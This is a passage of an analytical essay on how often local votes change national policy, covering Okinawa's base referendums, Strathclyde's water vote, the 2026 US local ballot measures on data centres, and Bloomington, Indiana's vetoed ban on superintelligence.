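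The amendment reached a Senate vote in September 2014 and received 54 votes to 42, six short of the 60 needed to end debate and 13 short of the 67 needed to pass if every senator voted. All 54 came from Democrats and their independent allies. Montana and Colorado both had two Democratic senators at the time, so the vote can't show whether a state referendum would have persuaded a senator whose party was opposed.

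Campaigners had chosen a demand that was unusually hard to meet. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, so 13 states can block one even if every other state has voted for it by three to one. Winning votes in friendly states could not produce those majorities. The ruling is still in place after more than a decade of local votes in favor of an amendment.

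### Okinawa

Okinawa, Japan's southernmost prefecture, hosts most of the roughly 54,000 American military personnel in the country. Its residents have opposed the national government's position in all three major local votes on the bases, and the government has never given way.

Okinawa's first vote, in September 1996, asked whether to reduce the bases and revise the agreement governing American forces. About nine in ten voters said yes, on a turnout of about 60 per cent. The vote came too late to have caused the agreement Japan and the United States had reached that April to close the Marine Corps' Futenma air base, in the middle of the city of Ginowan, and move it elsewhere in Okinawa. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan's Okinawa ousts anti-US base governor* (2026) connects the April agreement with mass protests after American servicemen raped a 12-year-old girl. Within days of the vote, Governor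 Masahide Ota, who had just lost a case in the Supreme Court, agreed to help the government renew leases on base land against the owners' wishes.

Nago, the city chosen for the replacement, voted in December 1997. More than 80 per cent of its electorate turned out, and about 53 per cent of voters opposed an offshore heliport. Three days later the mayor accepted the heliport and resigned, and his ally won the election to succeed him. The mayor of Maki, by contrast, had used his town's vote to stop a reactor, so the effect of a local vote can depend a great deal on who has to act on it. The government later replaced the heliport with a plan for runways on landfill at Henoko, on Nago's coast.

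On 24 February 2019 the whole prefecture voted on that landfill. Okinawa Prefecture reported 434,273 votes against, 114,933 in favour and 52,682 for "neither", on a turnout of 52.48 per cent. About 72 per cent of valid votes were against, equal to 38 per cent of the electorate. Several cities had refused to take part until the prefecture added "neither" as a third answer.

Opponents of the landfill won enough votes to trigger a rule requiring the governor, Denny Tamaki, to "respect" the result (South China Morning Post, 2019). He also had to notify the Japanese prime minister and the American president, but a prefecture could not require either leader to act. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said the plan would not change (Fox News, 2019). Construction continued the next day, and on 4 March the government began work on another section.

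### How the government overrode the prefecture

Okinawa did have a form of site control, because landfill at sea needs the governor's approval. Governor Hirokazu Nakaima gave it in 2013, but his successors tried to revoke it. They had a second opportunity to use this control because part of the seabed turned out to be so soft that it would need nearly 77,000 sand piles, which required a new permit.

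| The prefecture's step | The national response |
|---|---|
| October 2015: Governor Takeshi Onaga cancels the approval | December 2016: the Supreme Court rules the cancellation illegal |
| August 2018: the prefecture withdraws the approval, citing the soft seabed | The land minister suspends the withdrawal in October and annuls it in April 2019 |
| November 2021: Tamaki refuses the changed design | April 2022: the minister annuls the refusal and orders him to approve; the Supreme Court upholds the order in September 2023 |
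| Late 2023: Tamaki still refuses | 28 December 2023: after a High Court ruling, the minister approves the design in his place |

The defence ministry's Okinawa office started this process by complaining to the land minister under a law that mainly protects private citizens from unfair official decisions. Okinawa and many legal scholars thought it improper for one part of the government to judge another's complaint against the prefecture, but the courts allowed it. The minister's final step was execution by proxy, which lets the state carry out a duty that a governor refuses to perform.

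The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Okinawa Casts a Decisive Vote Against the Relocation of a US Base* said in 2019 that the referendum might help the prefecture in court. An earlier ruling against the prefecture had relied partly on a finding that Okinawans had not clearly expressed their opposition. The referendum made their opposition clear, but the prefecture still lost. At Maki, the courts had allowed the mayor to act on a referendum, but he was selling land that belonged to the town. Approving landfill is a national task that governors perform on the state's behalf, so the state could take it over. A locality has much weaker control over a site when the state has only delegated that control to it.

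Tamaki's refusal delayed work on the soft seabed by about two years. It is unclear how much of this delay the referendum caused, since he had won office in 2018 by opposing the base and would very likely have refused the permit anyway.

By the end of July 2026, contractors had put in about 3.64 million of the planned 20.18 million cubic metres of fill, or 18 per cent, according to the Communist Party newspaper *Akahata* (2026), which opposes the base. At the average pace since filling began in December 2018, the work would last until about 2060, though it may speed up now that the legal obstacles are gone. Filling began in a new part of Oura Bay, the deeper side of the site, in June 2026, and in July the Japanese and American governments agreed on landfill and ground improvement in every remaining area, including the soft seabed (*Akahata*).

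On 13 September 2026 Tamaki lost the governorship to Genta Koja, who accepts the move to Henoko, by 276,060 votes to 423,124. The result doesn't show that Okinawans now support the landfill. The Standard's *Japan ruling camp-backed candidate wins Okinawa governor race, backs US base relocation* reported exit polls in which 49.5 per cent of voters put the economy first and 20.9 per cent the bases. El Balad's *لأول مرة منذ 12 عاما..محافظة أوكيناوا اليابانية تنتخب حاكما* (2026), an Egyptian news report, noted that the prefecture had no effective means left to block the work. Some voters may therefore have seen little point in electing a governor who opposed it.

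The national government could also make opposition expensive. Okinawa's development budget had stayed near 260 billion yen a year under Tamaki since 2022, despite his requests for more. After Koja won, the government was considering more than 300 billion yen for 2027 (El Balad). But when Koja asked for a date for Futenma's return, ministers did not give one (Fakti.bg, *Okinawa requests a date for the return of the US Futenma base*, 2026). They expect the return in 2036 at the earliest.

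### Strathclyde's water

Campaigners can claim victory more easily in Strathclyde, the region around Glasgow, than in any other case. In 1994 its council held a postal referendum on the Conservative government's plan to take water and sewerage away from Scotland's regional councils. The government had already privatised water in England and Wales, and opponents believed Scotland would be next. More than a million people voted, and almost all rejected the plan.

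Parliament still moved water services from the councils to three new public authorities later that year, but it did not privatize them, and they remain in public ownership. Voters lost on local control, though most of them probably cared more about keeping water public.

The government had announced the three public authorities in July 1993, months before the vote, so the referendum cannot have caused that decision. Several other pressures could have contributed to it. Responses to an official consultation overwhelmingly opposed privatisation, the English sales had been unpopular, and the Conservatives held only 11 of Scotland's 72 seats in the House of Commons and may not have wanted to risk their remaining support there. The referendum could still have discouraged ministers from selling the new authorities later, but they had only three years to do so before losing power in 1997.

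To keep water public, ministers only had to refrain from privatizing it. This concession did not require negotiating with a foreign government, as a freeze did, or finding a two-thirds majority, as a constitutional amendment did, and it interfered little with their other plans.

### How often a national change follows

This section covers six campaigns, counting the Middle East votes as a separate one. Adding the Freeze, the nuclear votes in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (one campaign per country), and Vermont's GE resolutions makes eleven. In four of the eleven, a national government had done roughly what the voters wanted within about five years of the last votes: Vietnam, Iraq, the South Korean reactors and Scottish water.

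A national change followed a little over a third of the time, but there isn't good evidence that the votes were the main cause in any of the four cases. American troops left Vietnam and Iraq after years of war and changes of president. South Korea cancelled its reactors after a presidential election, and the British government had made its decision on Scottish water before Strathclyde voted. Local votes had their clearest effects on smaller things than national policy, such as helping to stop one reactor or worrying the White House into changing its presentation.

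The success rate also depends heavily on the time limit chosen. Campaigners against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq asked for immediate or rapid withdrawal, and with a two-year limit neither campaign would count as a success. With no limit, every campaign against a war would eventually count as one, because wars end. Eleven campaigns are too few for a precise estimate, and they are not a random sample. Campaigns that collapsed before a vote, as most of those in 1967 did, left far fewer records, and including them would probably lower the rate.

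## American local votes on AI data centres in 2026

From the start of 2026 to the midterm elections on 3 November, Americans voted on 47 local measures about data centres, 41 of them on election day. The side that wanted limits won 46 of the 47. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports these figures from a tally kept by the election reference site Ballotpedia.

Few campaigns in earlier decades won as consistently as those of 2026. But most of the 2026 measures were binding and relied on site control, as the town of Maki did when it withheld land from a reactor. Only nine of the November measures were advisory. These most closely resemble the votes on the nuclear freeze or Iraq, but even they concerned what a city, township or county should do about data centres within its own borders, rather than what Congress should do.

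### From one Wisconsin city to ten states

The March town meeting agenda in Royalton, Vermont, included a nonbinding question about a data centre moratorium. The first vote to get much national attention was a binding one on 7 April in Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb where Vantage Data Centers was planning a campus with President Trump's support. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the measure as a restriction on future data centres, so it did not apply to the Vantage project.

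Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, must now approve any tax incremental district with a base value of $10 million or more, or with project costs above that amount. Wisconsin cities can create these districts to pay for the roads and pipes a development needs, using the extra property tax the development later brings in. The measure requiring voter approval passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. It covers large districts of every kind, but Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) and other reports treated it as a vote on data centres.

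Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that Port Washington is in a county that has voted Republican for more than 20 years. That did not necessarily make it hostile to opposition to data centres. In the same week, voters in Festus, Missouri, in another heavily Republican county, ousted every incumbent on their city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre.

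In June, after months of controversy over one proposed data centre, residents of Monterey Park, in Los Angeles County, voted by 10,321 to 1,362 (88 per cent) to ban data centres throughout the city. Only another popular vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. An organiser told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that she hoped the vote would galvanise opponents elsewhere. By then, nearby Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park had passed temporary moratoriums without a popular vote.

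In early April Ballotpedia knew of five local measures in four states, and by November there were 41 in ten. Port Washington's campaigners had said their vote could be a blueprint for others, and some later campaigns may well have copied it. But many petitions were already circulating. Opponents of a rezoning in Frederick County, Maryland, filed 24,053 signatures on 19 March. The next day, residents of Wilmington, Ohio, filed 1,529 against rezoning land for a $6 billion data centre. Developers were proposing large projects in many places at once, which would have led to many petitions even if Port Washington had never voted.

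The count of 46 wins also leaves out campaigns that never reached the ballot. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Joplin, also in Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners succeeded without an election because the council repealed the ordinance they opposed instead of putting it to a vote.

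Self-selection also affects the measures that reached the ballot. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that residents, not officials, started more than half of the measures decided in November. Residents tend to start petitions where a project has already made people angry.

### Settling the November count

News outlets reported very different numbers of successful restrictions. Curi (2026), in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*, reported about two dozen the morning after the election. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave 33, with six more likely to follow. The numbers differed partly because returns were incomplete and partly because the outlets counted different things. In Ballotpedia's final tally, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed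 data centres and rejected 13 that would have permitted or supported them. All 40 results went against data centres, but only the 27 approved measures were successful restrictions.

| Type of measure, 3 November | Number | Went against data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | 17 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | 3 |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | 5 |
| Rezonings and other permissions for particular projects or sites | 6 | 6 |
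| Extra review of large developments | 1 | 0 |
| Advisory questions | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **41** | **40** |

Voters approved 27 measures, of which 25 were binding restrictions and two were advisory. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also gives a figure of 40 of 41, which counts every measure.

Some reports gave a total of 45 measures, which The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes to Redbud Consulting. The four extra measures are probably in Maine, where Ballotpedia included four measures but *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that eight towns approved temporary or permanent bans.

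The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where Applied Digital was already building a large data centre. About three-quarters of voters rejected the measure, which would have required extra review of big industrial projects. Michael Swartz, who led the petition, partly blamed the description that the town put on the ballot, and said "even I would've voted no." The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had also campaigned against the measure. A councilman feared that the company might try to detach its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

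Harwood's voters declined to add a step to the approval process for data centres when the town stood to lose money. Several headlines overstated this result by calling Harwood the only town to vote in favour of data centres.

### The nine advisory votes

Seven of the nine advisory questions were in Illinois. The percentages below come from *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026), a round-up of local reporting.

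| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Support future data centres? | 83.27% no |
| Granite City, Nameoki and Venice townships, Illinois | Support future data centres? | At least 74% no in each |
| Joliet, Illinois | Should the council approve data centres for AI? | Nearly 80% no |
| Bloomington, Illinois | Impose a moratorium on very large data centres? | 77.5% yes |
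| Morgan County, Illinois | Restrict data centres across the county? | Yes |
| Downe Township, New Jersey | Support data centres in the community? | No |
| Monroeville, Ohio | Should the village allow data centres? | No |

Opponents of data centres won between 77 and 80 per cent of the vote in both Joliet, where they had to vote no, and Bloomington, where they had to vote yes, so the wording of the questions does not explain the margins. Morgan County's result is less informative because the question left county officials to work out the restrictions, according to Common Dreams (2026).

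The results were also close to the polls. In September, 72 per cent of voters told Quinnipiac University that they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and an August survey by the news site Heatmap found 75 per cent opposed. The nuclear freeze, by contrast, did much worse on the ballot than in polls. Data centres were probably a more concrete subject, so voters had less reason to reconsider their views during a campaign.

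A national politician who had read either poll would have learned little from the votes, but local officials could learn more because pollsters rarely survey a single township.

Heather Groetecke led the petition drive in the four townships around Granite City, an industrial city near St. Louis. Grawitch reports in *Voters in Madison County say they don't want future data center development* that Groetecke had wanted a moratorium on the ballot, but advisers told her a nonbinding question would be easier to pass. She still expected it to send policymakers a strong message. City officials say the local project is on hold, as are proposals in two nearby towns, so the votes' immediate effect may be to discourage the next developer.

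A data centre project in Joliet could fail for a reason unrelated to the vote. Its developers are in a federal court dispute with ComEd, the electricity company, over $587 million in advance payments meant to keep the project's costs off other customers' bills. If the developers abandon the project, opponents may well credit the 80 per cent vote, as anti-nuclear groups credited Maki's referendum.

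Bloomington, Illinois, is the best case for testing whether officials acted on an advisory result. Its council passed a six-month pause on large data centres in May. In June, more than 100 township residents met and voted unanimously to put a permanent moratorium on the November ballot. Six days after the question passed, a resident told the council that the election gave it a mandate for a ban (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington council hears call for hyperscale data center ban*). Later in November, the council voted unanimously to extend the pause by two years for any project using more than 5 megawatts (Seils, 2026, *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years*).

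The council would probably have extended the pause even without the referendum, because the six-month pause passed in May was due to expire in November and the city had not finished writing its permanent rules. The referendum may have lengthened the extension or made councillors less willing to oppose it, but it did not get residents the permanent moratorium they had asked for.

### What the binding votes could stop

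Binding votes may come too late for the projects that prompted them. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer who has gone far enough with a project before the rules change can sometimes finish it under the old ones. Courts in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, have not settled when a data centre reaches that point.

Trenton, Ohio, voted about 80 to 20 to limit new data centres to 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already preparing a site there, and says the result does not affect it. Nick Owens, a lawyer whose group helped with ten successful charter campaigns in the state, replied that site work alone may not give the company a right to continue (WCPO, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

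Piqua voters adopted the same 25-megawatt limit and recalled three city commissioners on the same day. A year earlier, the city's commissioners had approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta on city land, using an emergency procedure to skip the usual three readings. A city spokesperson could not say whether the new limit would affect Meta's project, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

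A ban can also be expensive. In Urbana, where 76 per cent of voters approved a limit of 7.5 megawatts, the developer Thor Equities had already sued the city over an earlier moratorium and changes to its zoning code. Thor has offered the city $50 million to settle the suit and let the company build. If Urbana continues to fight the suit and loses, it could owe more than $100 million, a risk that an advisory vote would not have created.

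Binding limits already appear to be making existing sites more valuable. The National Law Review article advises owners that buildings with power and permits may command higher rents as new ones become harder to approve. This benefits companies that built early and gives others a reason to look for places more likely to approve data centres.

Some towns still approve data centres without public opposition. MultiState reports that officials in a Maine town unanimously approved one at the site of a closed paper mill after nobody came to speak for or against it. The mill's closure had cost the town hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue.

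### Bills, water, noise and secrecy

Electricity bills came up most often. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Home electricity prices have risen by more than 10 per cent nationally since 2024 and by more than 20 per cent in Ohio, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers are on the ballot in 10 states tomorrow* (2026). Fuel costs and ageing equipment explain part of the increase, but the independent monitor of PJM, the electricity market that serves Ohio, New Jersey and several other states, calls data centres a primary driver of higher capacity prices, the rates the market pays power plants to be available when demand peaks.

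A local ban does little about this problem. The market spreads those charges across the whole region, so residents who keep a data centre out of their town may still help pay for one in the next county. Their bills depend much more on how state and federal regulators divide the costs, which a town can influence only by lobbying.

Towns have more control over water, noise and land. Monterey Park's campaign said its ban would protect air quality and drinking water. A councilwoman in Bridgewater, New Jersey, defended a ban there by citing the water needed for cooling and the noise of fans and diesel generators. By then, more than 100 towns in the state, including Bridgewater, had banned data centres, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ towns are still fighting data centers*.

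Many residents also objected to how officials had made decisions. In Harwood, construction began less than a month after residents learned of the project. Organisers of a Google data centre tour asked St. Louis area officials, including Granite City's mayor, to sign nondisclosure agreements beforehand. Residents later accused the city's officials of negotiating a land sale before telling the public, which the mayor denied. Several measures, including those in Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, responded to such complaints by giving voters the power to approve large projects.

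Hardly any of these votes concerned AI as a technology. The most common restriction in the Midwest was a cap on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but excludes the huge ones that AI companies want. A town that feared AI itself would have little reason to allow it in smaller data centres. In a September poll by Rutgers University, 72 per cent of New Jersey adults opposed a data centre in their own town. Opposition was weaker for data centres farther away, but no group of respondents had a majority in favour of one anywhere in the state.

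Some people who voted against a data centre may have been thinking about job losses or dangerous AI, but the ballots could not record their reasons. Joliet's ballot question mentioned AI, but was only about whether the council should approve data centres to power it.

### State and federal responses

Politicians had begun to respond before the first of these votes. In the November 2025 elections, critics of data centres did well in states where developers were planning large ones, and Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and other Republicans were worried about rising electricity rates. By the time Port Washington voted, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to pause data centre construction nationwide. Bisnow reported that at least 11 states had considered restrictions or bans since late 2025.

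Few of the state proposals became law. The Bond Buyer reported that four Wisconsin bills on data centres failed before the legislature finished its general business for the year. In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. At least 21 Maine municipalities had adopted similar restrictions by the time eight towns voted in November, so local votes there partly substituted for the failed state law. Similarly, after a proposed Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts did not qualify for the 2026 ballot, towns there voted on the same limit themselves.

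The White House and companies had also acted before any of the year's local votes, so the votes did not cause these steps. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to make federal land available for data centres, where a town's zoning has much less force. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy so that its data centres would not raise local electricity prices. If local bans spread, federal land will become more useful to developers, and building there could get around the bans, much as federal pre-emption overrode Vermont's labelling law.

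The largest change after November came from a state election in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the governorship after campaigning for a moratorium on building data centres until the state passes a law on their effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. The state's legislative session ends in mid-2027. Texas accounts for 41 per cent of the new American capacity due in 2028, according to figures Curi cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Democrats also won in Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, which rank next for new capacity, and the winners in Ohio and Georgia favour restrictions.

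Curi estimates that nearly two-thirds of the data-centre capacity due in 2028 could face delays. She adds that most analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently, and that most data centres due in 2027 are already being built. One governor could therefore delay more building than all 41 local measures combined, each of which usually covered a single town.

A national pause remains unlikely. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) notes that Trump has spent months trying to persuade Americans to let the industry build. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. The new Congress will, however, include more members who campaigned on AI safety, such as Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Two more local votes were also due, in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December on whether to authorise bonds for two data centres,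 and in Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December on whether to ban data centres.

### Whether the local votes affected the midterms

The results of the 41 November measures cannot have influenced the midterms, because voters decided both on the same day. The campaigns for those measures could have, by bringing opponents of data centres to the polls or giving candidates an issue. The six earlier votes could also have influenced the midterms, but they were small. Voters in Port Washington and Monterey Park together cast fewer than 16,000 ballots.

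The results in Texas and Georgia are evidence against the local measures having a large effect on elections. Candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules for data centres won in both states, though neither had any of the 41 measures. Such a candidate also won in Ohio, which had more than half of them. The comparison is crude because these states differ in many other ways and Democrats did well across the country. A better test would compare turnout and swing in Ohio towns that had a measure with those in similar Ohio towns that did not.

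An NBC exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a high figure for a subject few candidates had mentioned two years earlier, and it is strong evidence that voters cared. It is little evidence of how much the issue changed the result. Voters could call several issues major, so the figure does not show whether AI mattered more than prices or would have changed anyone's choice. Someone who wanted more data centres could also have given the same answer. Because the question combined AI with data centres, the poll cannot separate voters worried about their electricity bills from those worried about the technology.

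Democratic candidates treated the subject as a way to win votes. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts against House Republicans who had voted in 2025 to weaken state AI laws, and several of those Republicans lost. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff went beyond data centres in his victory speech and attacked technology executives who warn that AI could cause human extinction while they continue to build it.

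These candidates could have picked up the issue from polls, the 2025 elections or crowded council meetings. The local votes were at most one more sign that it mattered. The votes had a clearer effect on local politicians, who saw colleagues in Piqua and Festus lose their seats over a data centre. A member of Congress has more reason to worry about Husted's defeat than about an advisory vote in Joliet.

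## Bloomington, Indiana, and local action against superintelligence

In 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, tried to limit AI itself rather than only data centres. (A different Bloomington, in Illinois, paused data centres.) In June councillors asked Congress for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match and then surpass people at every mental task. In November they voted to ban superintelligence within the city limits, defined here as AI that would far exceed people at nearly all such tasks. Residents did not vote on either measure, so the case shows how politicians respond to a local demand about AI, but not how a popular vote on one would turn out.

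### A resolution at the second attempt

Councillor Dave Rollo first proposed a moratorium resolution in 2023. It would have cost the city nothing, but he withdrew it after an hour's debate because too few colleagues supported it. The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn* reports that Indiana University told the council six hours before the meeting that it was worried about funding for its technology research. The head of the local economic development corporation also objected, saying the city should work with the university's researchers "rather than simply calling for a moratorium." Councillor Steve Volan doubted that the state would listen to Bloomington if the state's main university disagreed.

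The Nuclear Freeze met little local resistance in its first years because no local employer stood to lose from it. In Bloomington, a large employer thought it might lose from the measure against superintelligence, and the measure failed even though it was only symbolic.

Rollo tried again on 10 June 2026, and the council passed Resolution 2026-10 by 9–0. This time he had contacted the university's computing school, where researchers were working on safe and beneficial AI, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*. The council had also changed since 2023, when its 2026 president, Isak Nti Asare, who helped run a cybersecurity programme at the university, was still a candidate. AI had also advanced a great deal in those three years, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

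*On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomington Common Council, 2026) urges members of Congress to restrict AGI development unless AGI is guaranteed to pose no risk of human extinction. It also urges them to seek international agreements on the same terms, and invites other local governments to join Bloomington in raising awareness of the dangers. Mayor Kerry Thomson signed the text, and the city clerk had to send copies to Indiana's legislature, governor and members of Congress, and to the president.

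Nobody could give an absolute guarantee about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so the moratorium would in practice be close to a permanent ban. The resolution doesn't say who would judge whether a developer had met the condition. Its preamble has 18 footnotes, mostly citing warnings from AI researchers and executives in news reports, open letters and interviews. Members of Congress could already have read those warnings, so the only new information for them in the resolution was that nine local politicians took the warnings seriously.

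### What the ordinance would ban

Rollo introduced Ordinance 2026-29 in October. The council passed it 7–0 on 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, with two members absent. Its main clause forbids anyone to distribute superintelligence, or deploy it "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City", according to the text quoted in RedState (2026), a hostile opinion article. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* gives the ordinance's definition of superintelligence as technology capable of improving itself autonomously and of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence.

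The ordinance is therefore narrower in one respect than the council's June resolution, which asked Congress to stop companies from developing AGI. The city's ban would apply only to distributing or deploying a finished system. A company could build a superintelligence in California without breaking Bloomington's law. If it then let someone in Bloomington use the system through an app, it would break the law even if it had no servers in Indiana, as RedState points out.

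WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the city could impose civil penalties or refer a violation to the county prosecutor. A continuing violation would carry a fine of up to $2,500 a day. Rollo assured colleagues in a memo that the city would have "complete enforcement discretion", so it would never have to spend money on a case. He designed the ban as a temporary measure until the state or federal government passed its own law.

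Councillors amended the draft before they passed it. They removed possible fines for people who use a banned system, and Rollo told Indiana Public Media that he had meant to target only developers and those who deploy the technology. They also removed a rule that 95 per cent of eligible voters would have to agree before the city could repeal the ban. No realistic election could have met that condition. Turnout was very high, at 88 per cent, in the nuclear referendum in the Japanese town of Maki, and even a unanimous vote there would have fallen short.

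RedState mocks the 95 per cent rule and treats it as still in force, but it seems to be describing the draft. It also says that Indiana law lets a city hold an election only if the state legislature has expressly authorised it. If that is right, Bloomington's councillors could not have put the ban to a popular vote, even an advisory one, without that authorisation.

### The mayor's veto

The city clerk gave Thomson the ordinance on 9 November. On 19 November, her last day to decide, she announced she would not sign it, which counts as a veto under Indiana law. Askins (2026) reports in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that the council could override her with six of its nine votes, one fewer than the ordinance had received, and that its first chance would be on 2 December. Rollo said he still hoped to work with her on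 a version she would sign.

Thomson said the risks of increasingly autonomous AI "deserve serious consideration", but she objected to the ordinance on practical grounds. She asked how the city would identify a violation, what authority it had to regulate one, and what enforcement would require. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), which prints her full statement, shows that she was especially troubled by the possible need to monitor private digital activity, because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance.

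That worry arises because an AI system reaches its users over the internet, whereas Vermont could enforce its labelling law by looking at packages on shop shelves. To prove that a company had distributed a banned system in Bloomington, the city would probably need to know what somebody there was running. Removing the fines for users made the ordinance less threatening to residents but didn't solve this problem. If a company openly advertised a superintelligence, however, the city could use the company's own claims as evidence.

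Thomson also feared that the ban would discourage entrepreneurs and researchers from investing in the city. Rollo had already addressed this concern at a council meeting the night before, when he said that what the ban covered was "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU". He praised the university's researchers for keeping humans in control of their systems. His answer would reassure investors who trusted the city always to read the ordinance as he does, but Askins observes that its technical boundaries were still unsettled, which might worry more cautious investors.

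The mayor signed the resolution in June and vetoed the ordinance five months later, although the same councillor had sponsored both and given much the same reasons for each. Asking Congress for a moratorium required nothing from her, whereas she would have been responsible for enforcing the ban. Vermont's town resolutions on engineered crops had likewise required nothing of the towns, and the governor vetoed the liability bill that followed. Local officials' endorsement of a limit on AI is probably just as weak a guide to what they would do if they had to administer it.

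### Whether hundreds of cities would change anything

Rollo concedes that nobody could enforce the ban at present, since experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence and when it will arrive, and that a fine of $2,500 a day would not matter to a company like OpenAI. But he believes lawmakers at higher levels would take the subject seriously if there were, as he told Indiana Public Media, "a quilt work of hundreds of cities saying the same thing."

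Fred Cate, an Indiana University law professor who specialises in cybersecurity, agrees that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation, but he called the ordinance "pointless", though well intentioned. He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong", which would leave people unsure how strong is too strong. He would rather the city regulated things it controls, such as cameras over its roads and the digital technology its police buy.

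Cate and Rollo both expect the ordinance to do little in Bloomington, and Cate's comments are mostly about its effect there. They disagree about whether a law that does nothing locally can still have an effect in Washington.

The Freeze is a fairly direct test of Rollo's theory, because hundreds of city councils endorsed it. The campaign got Congress to debate the subject, but the House passed only a weakened, nonbinding resolution, and the Senate rejected the freeze. Hundreds of localities have also called for a constitutional amendment on campaign spending without getting one. Rollo may therefore be right that hundreds of cities could force a debate, but these cases give much less reason to expect a law.

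He could reply that those cities passed resolutions, while Bloomington's council tried to pass a law with penalties. Vermont's food-labelling law did lead to a federal one, but by imposing costs on companies. On Rollo's reading, Bloomington's ban covers no product now on sale, so companies have nothing to change and no reason to lobby for a national standard. If a court read the definition broadly enough to include existing systems, companies would care a great deal, but the ban would then do what Rollo has promised local businesses it won't.

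The fines could become significant if enough cities charged them. At $2,500 a day, one city could collect $912,500 a year, and 300 cities could collect about $274 million. But a city could charge a fine only after a company had released a superintelligence. If Rollo is right that such a system would be "a deadly risk for everyone", a fine would then be little use. He has also suggested that local bans could help individuals sue AI companies and obtain injunctions. An injunction stopping a company before release would be far more useful than a fine, but the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that the system met the definition and that the city had the authority to ban it.

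The ordinance's only clear effect was publicity. Indiana Public Media said it caused "a huge stir" among people who follow AI, and Thomson acknowledged in her veto statement that it had helped advance a national conversation. But much of the attention was mocking. Some critics called the vote political theatre, and Cate said that everyone he had sent articles about it had laughed out loud. Ridicule could make other councils reluctant to follow, which would be a serious problem for a strategy that depends on hundreds of them.

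### Other cities

Peter Jensen, president of a campaign group, the Safe AI Forever Institute, called the vote the first law to ban superintelligence and urged more cities to copy it. This was premature, since the mayor had not yet decided. Indiana Public Media said only that Bloomington "may be the first city" to pass such a ban.

A similar-sounding proposal in Portland, Oregon, appears to have a different aim. The council's president, Jamie Dunphy, wants a year-long moratorium on AI until the city has written safeguards into its code. In a letter to the council, *Opposition to Proposed Chapter 34.20*, Owendoff (2026) objects that Portland already has a team to review proposed uses of AI and has approved Microsoft's Copilot for its employees. These objections suggest that the moratorium concerns the city government's own use of AI, not what companies may develop. Dunphy argued for it at a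 committee meeting on 29 October, before Bloomington voted, so he was not responding to the ban's passage.

A city has full control over what software it buys. Portland's moratorium would therefore avoid most of the enforcement and authority problems that Thomson raised, and it is closer to the kind of local rule that Cate recommended. But it would put very little pressure on AI developers, who would lose at most one customer for a year.

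### The proposals in Congress

In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that they have since introduced it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and that both versions are in committee. The pause would last until a federal safety and review process was operating. The plan includes a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules and review models, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

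| Measure | AI covered | Effect | Status |
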